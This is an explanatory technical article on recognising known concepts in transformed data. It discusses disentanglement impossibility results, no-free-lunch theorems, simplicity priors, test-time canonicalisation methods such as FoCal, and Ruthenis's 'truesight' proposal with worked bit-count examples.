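Many researchers have tried to find concepts without labels by learning disentangled representations, in which each number corresponds to one independent factor behind the data. For pictures of discs, the factors might be size and brightness, and a size detector could then read off one of the numbers. Locatello and colleagues proved in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2018) that learning such representations without labels is impossible in general unless one makes assumptions about both the data and the learning method.

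Suppose size z₁ and brightness z₂ vary independently, each following a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Define two other factors by

u₁ = (z₁ + z₂) / √2 and u₂ = (z₁ − z₂) / √2.

This rotates and reflects the cloud of possible values. Because the cloud is round, u₁ and u₂ also vary independently and follow the same bell curve. Size and brightness can be recovered from u₁ and u₂, so any program that draws discs from their size and brightness has a counterpart that draws the same discs from u₁ and u₂. The two programs produce identical collections of pictures.

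Yet each rival factor mixes size and brightness. If size goes from 1 to 2 while brightness stays at 1, u₁ goes from 1.41 to 2.12 and u₂ from 0 to 0.71. *Enforcing and Discovering Structure in Machine Learning* (2021), Locatello's thesis, shows more generally that changing any one true factor changes every factor of the rival model. If the true factors don't follow bell curves, the proof reshapes each one into a bell curve, rotates them, and reshapes the results back.

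A learner that sees only the pictures cannot tell which program made them. Even infinitely many pictures would not help, as *A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020) points out. The learner's representation can separate size from brightness or u₁ from u₂, but not both. Its supposed size detector might therefore respond to size plus brightness and fire on a small, very bright disc. Contrast-consistent search had a similar problem, because a probe for "Banana" could satisfy its loss just as well as a probe for truth could.

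The proof covers only factors that vary independently, although in *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020) Locatello and colleagues expect a similar result for related factors. The proof also allows the rival program to be any function. Locatello and colleagues say that learning disentangled representations may still be possible in practice, since real data have structure that the theorem ignores and some methods may naturally favour the true factors. Sparse autoencoders rely on one such assumption, that few features are active at once. Labels can also help identify the true factors. For example, a few discs of known size but different brightness would show that u₁ is not size.

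### What the theorems do not imply

Sterkenburg and Grünwald reject some readers' conclusion from Wolpert's theorem that no learning algorithm is better than any other, mainly because of the fourth assumption. Giving all 16 two-bit functions equal weight makes the label of 10 equally likely to be 0 or 1, whatever the other three labels are. With any number of inputs, the equal weighting already assumes that the examples carry no information about unseen cases. Learning is then impossible, so all algorithms do equally badly.

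Wolpert anticipated the objection and put the burden of proof on an algorithm's users, who would have to show that the real distribution of problems suits it. Sterkenburg and Grünwald answer that Wolpert has not justified his own distribution, which weights all problems equally, and they doubt that it makes sense to assign objective probabilities to all possible learning problems. However, rejecting equal weighting does not provide a better weighting.

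A weaker statement holds without any weighting. For every algorithm that works from data alone, there is a problem on which it fails and another algorithm succeeds. The learner that ignores the order of the bits can never learn "the first bit is on", while a learner that assumes only the first bit matters learns it after seeing 00 and 11. So no single algorithm of this kind can be a general detector for all concepts in all encodings.

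Sterkenburg and Grünwald add that many standard algorithms take two inputs: the data and a model, which states what the user assumes about the problem. We can then ask whether the algorithm makes good use of the model. If the model is the 8 functions of two bits that ignore their order, a learner that picks the function with the fewest errors on 00, 01 and 11 always gets 10 right, while one that picks the function with the most errors always gets it wrong. The first learner is therefore better relative to this model. In an equivariant network, the symmetry group is part of the model.

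This justifies the method but not the assumption. Sterkenburg and Grünwald acknowledge that each assumption needs its own support, which usually comes from earlier experience and rests on further assumptions. They think this is closer to how scientists work than searching for one principle that would justify all learning.

### One preference for simplicity

Goldblum and colleagues argue more hopefully in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* (2023) that real problems share a great deal of structure, so one general assumption, a preference for simple answers, can serve many of them. They measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, K(x), the length of the shortest program that outputs x in a fixed programming language.

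Almost all strings are complex by this measure. There are fewer than 2ⁿ⁻²⁰ programs shorter than n − 20 bits, so fewer than one n-bit string in a million has such a short description. The same holds for lists of labels, so an average over all possible labellings is almost entirely an average over random ones. Goldblum and colleagues say random labellings are extremely uncommon in practice. They cite earlier work showing that a preference for simple labellings is enough for learning when the true labelling is simple.

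In the two-bit example, the labels 0, 0 and 1 for 00, 01 and 11 fit two rules, "the first bit is on" and "both bits are on". The first rule has a shorter description in most programming languages, so a learner that favours shorter descriptions can learn it, although the symmetric learner could not. That learner will be wrong about 10 if the second rule is the true one. A language with a single command for "both" might make the second rule's description shorter instead. The choice of language matters less for long data, because changing it lengthens a description by at most the length of a program that translates one language into the other.

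The argument counters the claim that all learners are equal in practice, but it does not refute the weaker theorem, because a learner that prefers simplicity still fails on complex labellings. It also depends on an observation about the world that could be wrong for a particular kind of data.

A short description can also exist without anyone being able to find it. Suppose a long English text is encrypted with a modern cipher. A program can reproduce the ciphertext from a compressed copy of the text, the encryption method and a 128-bit key, so the ciphertext is only slightly more complex than the text. Without the key, however, the ciphertext looks random to every practical test, and no algorithm can compute K(x) for all x. A preference for simplicity therefore favours the right reading but gives a detector no feasible way to find it. By contrast, a one-time pad with a truly random key produces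 ciphertext that almost certainly has no short description.

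## Searching for a transformation that reveals a known pattern

Someone with only a finished detector usually has an easier task than a codebreaker. Suppose the detector works well on upright photographs, but the new photograph is sideways. The user can't change the detector to handle rotation, perhaps because retraining it would cost too much, but can rotate the photograph before running the detector.

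### Averaging and canonicalising

The user can average the detector's scores over all transformed copies, or canonicalise the input by running the detector f on only one copy:

F(x) = f(x*), where x* is the copy gx with the lowest value of E(gx).

E is a scoring function, often called an energy, that should give the upright copy the lowest score. Turning the photograph only reorders its copies, so the lowest-scoring copy and the output stay the same. This works for any detector, as long as two different copies never tie for the lowest score. If the output should turn with the image, as an outline of the dog should, the user turns the result back at the end.

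Suppose a dog detector gives 0.9 for the upright photograph and 0.1 for each of the other three orientations. Averaging gives 0.3 for every orientation, so a detector with a threshold of 0.5 always misses the dog. Canonicalisation gives 0.9 if E picks the upright copy and 0.1 if it picks another. Both methods are exactly invariant, but either can give the wrong answer.

They also differ in how much computation they need. The last column of the table is for a family of transformations with five parameters, a rotation angle plus a stretch and a shear along each of two axes. Trying 20 values for each parameter gives 20⁵ = 3.2 million copies.

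| Method | Four rotations | Five continuous quantities |
|---|---|---|
| Average over all copies | 4 detector runs | 3.2 million detector runs |
| Score all copies, keep the best | 4 scoring runs, 1 detector run | 3.2 million scoring runs, 1 detector run |
| Predict the transformation with a network | 1 network run, 1 detector run | 1 network run, 1 detector run |

With four rotations, any of these methods is practical, and scoring takes less compute than averaging only if E takes less compute to run than the detector. For the larger family, the first two methods need shortcuts. Tahmasebi and Weber proved that averaging over a random sample of copies approximates the full average. A search can also score only a sample, but may miss the right copy. The third method avoids the search but needs a network that can predict the transformation.

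### A small network that predicts the rotation

In *Equivariant Adaptation of Large Pretrained Models*, Mondal, Panigrahi and colleagues (2023) trained such a network for SAM, Meta's Segment Anything Model, which traces the outlines of objects in images. Their canonicaliser is a small group-convolutional network that gives each of the four orientations a probability. Rotating the image by a quarter turn shifts these probabilities by one place, so the predicted rotation also changes by a quarter turn.

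This alone doesn't make the canonical image upright. A network that turned every photograph upside down would be just as consistent, but SAM would then receive images unlike those it was trained on. In an earlier version of the method, the canonicaliser learned only from the errors of the classifier that received its output. After training on small photographs that were nearly all upright, it still rotated them to angles spread evenly around the circle.

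Mondal and colleagues fixed this with an extra loss. For each ordinary photograph x, they minimise

L = −log p(no rotation | x).

The canonicaliser can be trained without rotated photographs. Once it has learned to leave an upright image unchanged, its built-in symmetry makes it turn a rotated copy of that image back upright. Training it for SAM with this loss required neither labels nor running SAM.

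They tested two sizes of canonicaliser on SAM and on an older model, Mask R-CNN. The scores are mean average precision out of 100, which measures how well the predicted outlines match the true ones.

| Canonicaliser | SAM, upright | SAM, average of four rotations | Mask R-CNN, upright | Mask R-CNN, average of four rotations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62.3 | 58.8 | 45.6 | 27.7 |
| 0.2 million weights | 59.3 | 59.3 | 35.8 | 35.8 |
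| 1.9 million weights | 62.1 | 62.1 | 44.5 | 44.5 |

The larger canonicaliser added 0.3% to SAM's 641 million weights and 7.3% to its running time, whereas averaging would have required four runs of SAM. The gain for SAM was modest because SAM was already fairly robust to rotation. The smaller canonicaliser was just as symmetric, but it often selected the wrong orientation and lowered Mask R-CNN's score on upright images by almost 10 points.

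The method also worked for objects represented as 3D point clouds. One classifier's accuracy fell from 90.3% to 33.8% when the objects could rotate about any axis instead of only the vertical one. With a canonicaliser, it reached 90.2%. For photographs, however, Mondal and colleagues had trouble training a network to predict continuous angles. They also note that the canonicaliser must be equivariant, which limits the method to transformations that someone can already build into a network.

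### FoCal: keeping the most typical version

*Test-Time Canonicalization by Foundation Models for Robust Perception* (Singhal, Feng and colleagues, 2025) replaced the trained canonicaliser with a search. Their method, FoCal, generates different versions of an image and keeps the one that looks most like an ordinary photograph, on the assumption that the detector works best on such images.

Two existing models do the ranking. The first is CLIP, which gives each version x a similarity score s_c(x) for every category c on a list, such as the 1,000 categories of ImageNet. The CLIP energy is

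E_CLIP(x) = mean of s_c(x) − 0.5 × maximum of s_c(x),

so it tends to be low when one category stands out. The second is Stable Diffusion, an image generator trained to remove noise from pictures. FoCal adds known noise ε to the image, asks the generator for its estimate ε′, and measures the squared error:

E_diff(x) = average of |ε − ε′|².

The error should be smaller for pictures like those in the generator's training data. FoCal keeps the version with the lowest weighted sum of the two energies. In a test on rotated images, CLIP alone found the correct orientation 68.9% of the time, Stable Diffusion 82.7%, and both together 89.5%.

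When there are only a few rotations to check, FoCal tries them all. For continuous changes such as a shift in colour, it uses Bayesian optimisation, which makes a rough estimate of how the energy varies, based on the versions tried so far, and uses it to choose the next version to try. This usually takes 50 to 100 evaluations.

The next table shows accuracy on ImageNet photographs, either upright or turned by a random multiple of 45 degrees. Here FoCal used only the CLIP energy, to save computation.

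| Classifier | Upright | Upright, with FoCal | Rotated | Rotated, with FoCal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 75.2% | 66.3% | 50.1% | 63.5% |
| Vision transformer | 80.4% | 73.6% | 59.6% | 71.9% |
| CLIP | 77.1% | 75.2% | 67.0% | 73.9% |

FoCal improves accuracy on rotated images but reduces it on upright ones, because it sometimes turns an image that was already upright. If only one photograph in ten is rotated, FoCal lowers the ResNet-50's overall accuracy. On a set of smaller photographs, rotation reduced CLIP's accuracy to 65.4%. Averaging over rotated copies raised it to 82.8%, and FoCal raised it to 93.7%, which fits the earlier point that averaging dilutes the right answer.

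FoCal can also use transformations that have no formula, such as viewing an object from behind. The generative model TRELLIS can estimate an object's full shape and draw it from any angle. Singhal and colleagues used it to generate 60 views of each object and kept the most typical one. For the least favourable starting viewpoints, accuracy rose from 12% to 62%. The guarantee of invariance no longer holds, because TRELLIS may reconstruct a different shape from each starting view.

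A similar test on frames from real videos is less convincing than it first appears. The researchers selected frames for which the classifier had given the right answer a probability below 0.3, so almost any change was likely to help. FoCal raised accuracy on these frames from 5.7% to 49.5%, but rotating them by a random angle raised it to 38.8%, and always using one fixed view from TRELLIS raised it to 45.9%.

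The most typical version of an image isn't always the accurate one. In a test of colour correction, FoCal's median error was 6.4 degrees, compared with 1.3 degrees for a specialised method, because FoCal corrects towards ordinary lighting rather than neutral white. It would also fail to turn an upside-down 9 the right way up, because the image already looks like a typical 6.

The search is also slow. Singhal and colleagues estimate that a search with eight rotations and five steps of the diffusion model takes about 56 times the computation of a single CLIP run, compared with 8 times for averaging. Searching over 3D views took about 13 seconds per image. A person still has to tell FoCal whether to vary the rotation, colour or viewpoint, and the researchers describe automating this choice as an open question.

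### Scores from the classifier's own training data

*Zero-Shot Test-Time Canonicalization using Out-of-Distribution Scoring* (Lindner, Schmidt and colleagues, June 2026) is a successor that does not use CLIP or Stable Diffusion. Its energy is an out-of-distribution score, taken from methods for detecting inputs unlike a classifier's training data. Lindner and colleagues compared about twenty such scores and nine search methods.

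The best scores measure how far the classifier's activations for a new image are from the nearest activations stored from many training images. The best search overall was a simple one that tries scattered combinations of rotation, scaling and shear, then adjusts the best few in small steps.

One test used ImageNet objects that had been cut out, rotated and pasted onto new backgrounds. A ResNet-50 classified 48.0% correctly on its own, 54.9% with averaging over 16 rotations, and 60.7% with the distance score. A score based only on the classifier's final outputs reached 48.3%, so nearly all of the gain depended on which score was used. One possible reason is that a classifier can be confident about an image it misclassifies.

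To protect images that are already upright, Lindner and colleagues add two gates. The first starts a search only if the input's score is above a threshold. The second accepts the result only if the search has lowered the score. With both gates, the classifier keeps most of its accuracy on ordinary inputs, but it gains less on transformed ones because some of them score too low to start a search. On harder datasets, the second gate had to require that the score fall by a clear margin.

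Several of their findings warn against a careless search:

- Settings that made a score good at spotting transformed images did not always make it good at finding the transformation to undo.
- The score usually has many low points. Allowing too wide a range of transformations "wastes samples and admits spurious minima", which are transformed versions that score well but are wrong.
- On handwritten digits, the search did better with less shear and scaling than it would have needed to undo the distortions completely.

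Where retraining is possible, it still works much better than searching. On a set of handwritten letters and digits, a classifier trained on transformed copies correctly classified 83.2% of ordinary images and 82.1% of transformed ones. An ordinary classifier that used the search without gates got 64.4% and 56.1%.

### Learning the range of transformations

Both search methods need someone to set the range of transformations. Augerino, a method introduced in *Learning Invariances in Neural Networks* (2020), learns the range from training data. According to *Grounding inductive biases in natural images* (2021), it averages a network's outputs over transformations drawn at random from a uniform distribution with six adjustable widths, one for each basic kind of change, such as rotation. If θ is the width for rotation, the angle lies between −θ/2 and θ/2. Training adjusts the widths together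 with the network's weights to minimise

prediction error − λ × (reward for width),

where λ sets the strength of the reward.

Without the reward, training would do little to make the network invariant. *Rotating spiders and reflecting dogs* (2021) explains that a wider range of transformations helps on new data but doesn't reduce the error on the training data. The reward widens the range until the extra transformations start to cause errors.

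In one test, the correct labels stayed the same under rotations of up to 45 degrees in either direction. Augerino learned this range, and so did AugNet, a later method presented in *Deep invariant networks with differentiable augmentation layers* (2022). But AugNet missed the correct angle when trained with Augerino's reward. The learned range therefore depends on both the data and how the designer defines the reward.

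Augerino also applies one distribution to all inputs. A spider seen from above may face in any direction, while a photographed dog is usually upright, so no single range of rotation suits both. Later methods learn a separate range for each class or each image. However, as Singhal and colleagues point out, all these methods depend on their training data and can't adapt to a new kind of transformation after training.

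### Ruthenis's proposal

Ruthenis's idea of "truesight" combines a search with a distribution over transformations, but he wants the distribution to cover any change of encoding and to depend on what the system has already recognised. In *Synthesizing Standalone World-Models, Part 2*, he describes a system that draws a sequence of transformations, applies it to the data, and checks whether the result matches a known concept. If not, it draws again.

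What the system has already recognised makes some draws more likely than others. After recognising a dog, it should assign a higher probability to seeing the same dog a moment later, and perhaps to seeing the dog's owner nearby. Recognising a spiral galaxy should raise the probability of finding stars. Ruthenis thinks people do something similar when they try several readings of an ambiguous sentence, or wonder whether a shape in a confusing painting is a face or an arm. He believes much of science works this way too.

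He begins by supposing that a computer with unlimited power has already worked out which concepts tend to occur together across all possible worlds, with simpler worlds counting for more. He does not explain how to compute this distribution.

### A reconstruction as a formula

Ruthenis gives no formula. He mentions "one obvious way" to formalise the idea but would rather avoid it, and doesn't say what it is. The following is a reconstruction based on his description. It gives each transformation t a score in bits,

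score(t) = −log₂ P(t | C) + B(tx | L),

and prefers the lowest. The first term is the cost of specifying the transformation, given the set C of concepts already recognised. The second is the number of bits needed to describe the transformed data tx using the library L of known concepts. If t has an inverse, the two parts together are enough to recover the original data.

Suppose a scanned digit is 8 pixels wide and 8 high, and each pixel is black or white. Listing the pixels takes 64 bits. The library contains a template for each of the ten digits, in a font where a 9 is an upside-down 6. Naming a template takes log₂ 10 = 3.3 bits, and giving the number of scanned pixels that differ from it takes another 6. If two pixels differ, there are 2,016 ways to choose them from the 64, so identifying them takes 11.0 bits, and the whole description takes 3.3 + 6 + 11.0 = 20.3 bits.

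Suppose that, before reading anything else on the page, the system gives a probability of 97% to leaving the digit alone and 1% to each of the three turns. Encoding the choice to leave it alone then takes 0.04 bits, and encoding any one of the turns takes 6.6 bits. If the system could recognise the other digits on the page only after a half-turn, it gives the half-turn 97% and every other option 1%.

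| Turn | Best match | Bits for the digit | Total for the first digit read | Total if the other digits needed a half-turn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6, with 2 wrong pixels | 20.3 | 20.3 | 26.9 |
| Half-turn | 9, with 2 wrong pixels | 20.3 | 26.9 | 20.3 |
| Either quarter-turn | A poor match, with 18 wrong pixels | 61.0 | 67.6 | 67.6 |

The system reads the first digit on a page as a 6, but reads the same pixels as a 9 if the page seems to be upside down. A detector that is invariant under half-turns can't do this, and neither can FoCal, which processes each image separately. Describing the image using either quarter-turn takes more than the 64 bits needed to list its pixels, so the system should reject both.

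FoCal uses only the second part of the score. Its energies roughly measure how improbable an image is, and it treats every available transformation as equally likely. The margin that Lindner and colleagues require works like a small penalty for making any change. They found that the margin helped on sketches, which is some evidence that the first part of the score is useful.

### Finding patterns in noise

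The first term also protects against false discoveries. Suppose the system may flip any set of pixels. For any picture, even random noise, one of the 2⁶⁴ possible transformations produces a perfect 6, so a search that stops at the first familiar pattern would find a 6 in every picture. But if all 2⁶⁴ transformations are equally likely, specifying one takes 64 bits. The total is then 64 + 3.3 + 6 = 73.3 bits, which is more than listing the pixels would take.

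At most 2^20.3, or about 1.3 million, of the 1.8 × 10¹⁹ possible pictures can have a description as short as 20.3 bits, so the chance that random noise would produce one of them is less than one in ten trillion.

This protection requires the probabilities to be fixed before the search. Someone who adjusts them after seeing the data can give any transformation a high probability, just as people who chose their own rules found Bacon's messages in Shakespeare. One can estimate the probabilities for scanned digits by counting how often pages are upside down. But nobody knows how to list the transformations that lead from an event to a newspaper article about it, let alone give them probabilities. The no-free-lunch results imply that no single choice of probabilities suits every possible world, so Ruthenis has to assume that the real world favours simple transformations.

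### The cost of searching

If a system draws transformations at random from P, it needs 1/P draws on average to find a particular one. A 6.6-bit transformation takes about 100 draws, and every additional bit doubles the number. With 100 basic transformations, there are 100⁶ = 10¹² possible six-step sequences. If all of them are equally likely, a system that draws a thousand per second needs about 32 years on average to find the right one.

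Knowing the context can greatly shorten the search. In the digit example, it raises the half-turn from one draw in a hundred to almost every draw. Signs of partial progress would also help, as they do for people who break simple ciphers by hand. FoCal's optimiser relies on them, because a slightly better colour usually has a slightly better energy. A half-finished translation from one programming language to another may give no such signal.

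In *Research Agenda*, Ruthenis acknowledges a deeper problem. Recognising a concept in a new encoding requires a library of known concepts, because otherwise the search is intractable. But building that library requires recognising differently encoded examples of the same concept. He treats this as a separate problem, which he calls dataset assembly, and describes his progress on it as "basically greenfield".

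Small improvements on each task could perhaps help with the other. Lindner and colleagues cite a 2025 method that learns from badly aligned images while gradually realigning them. However, that method is designed for images known to differ in pose, whereas Ruthenis's system would also have to discover what kind of difference to look for.

Some transformations, such as turning photographs of eyes into the word "eye", require the ability to recognise the concept. A generative model can turn a sentence about a dog into a picture, much as TRELLIS generates unseen views, but such a model already has most of the ability the search was supposed to provide.

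### Deducing the transformation

One commenter on Ruthenis's post suspects that people search explicitly only when something goes wrong, and suggests working out the right transformation from the most noticeable parts of the data. For example, a program looking for a dog in an image could find the most prominent parts, join them into lines, and check whether the lines have a dog's proportions, instead of sliding a template across the image at every position and size. For a moving pattern in the Game of Life, the program could first collect all the cells that changed, which would show the pattern's trail.

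Existing methods use both approaches. The canonicaliser for SAM deduces the rotation in one step, while FoCal searches for it. Lindner and colleagues' first gate matches the commenter's guess about people, because it starts a search only when an input looks unusual. Deduction is much faster, but it needs parts that remain noticeable in the new encoding. A rotated dog still has legs and ears in the right proportions, but the word "dog" has no such parts. In a simple cipher, letter frequencies can play the same role as the legs and ears. The commenter's suggestion is also only a sketch.

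Ruthenis's proposal remains unformalised and untested. He offered small rewards in September 2025 for pointing out serious problems or relevant research, but no follow-up from 2026 appears to define the distribution or run the loop on any data. FoCal and its successor are the closest working systems, and in both a person chooses the transformations.
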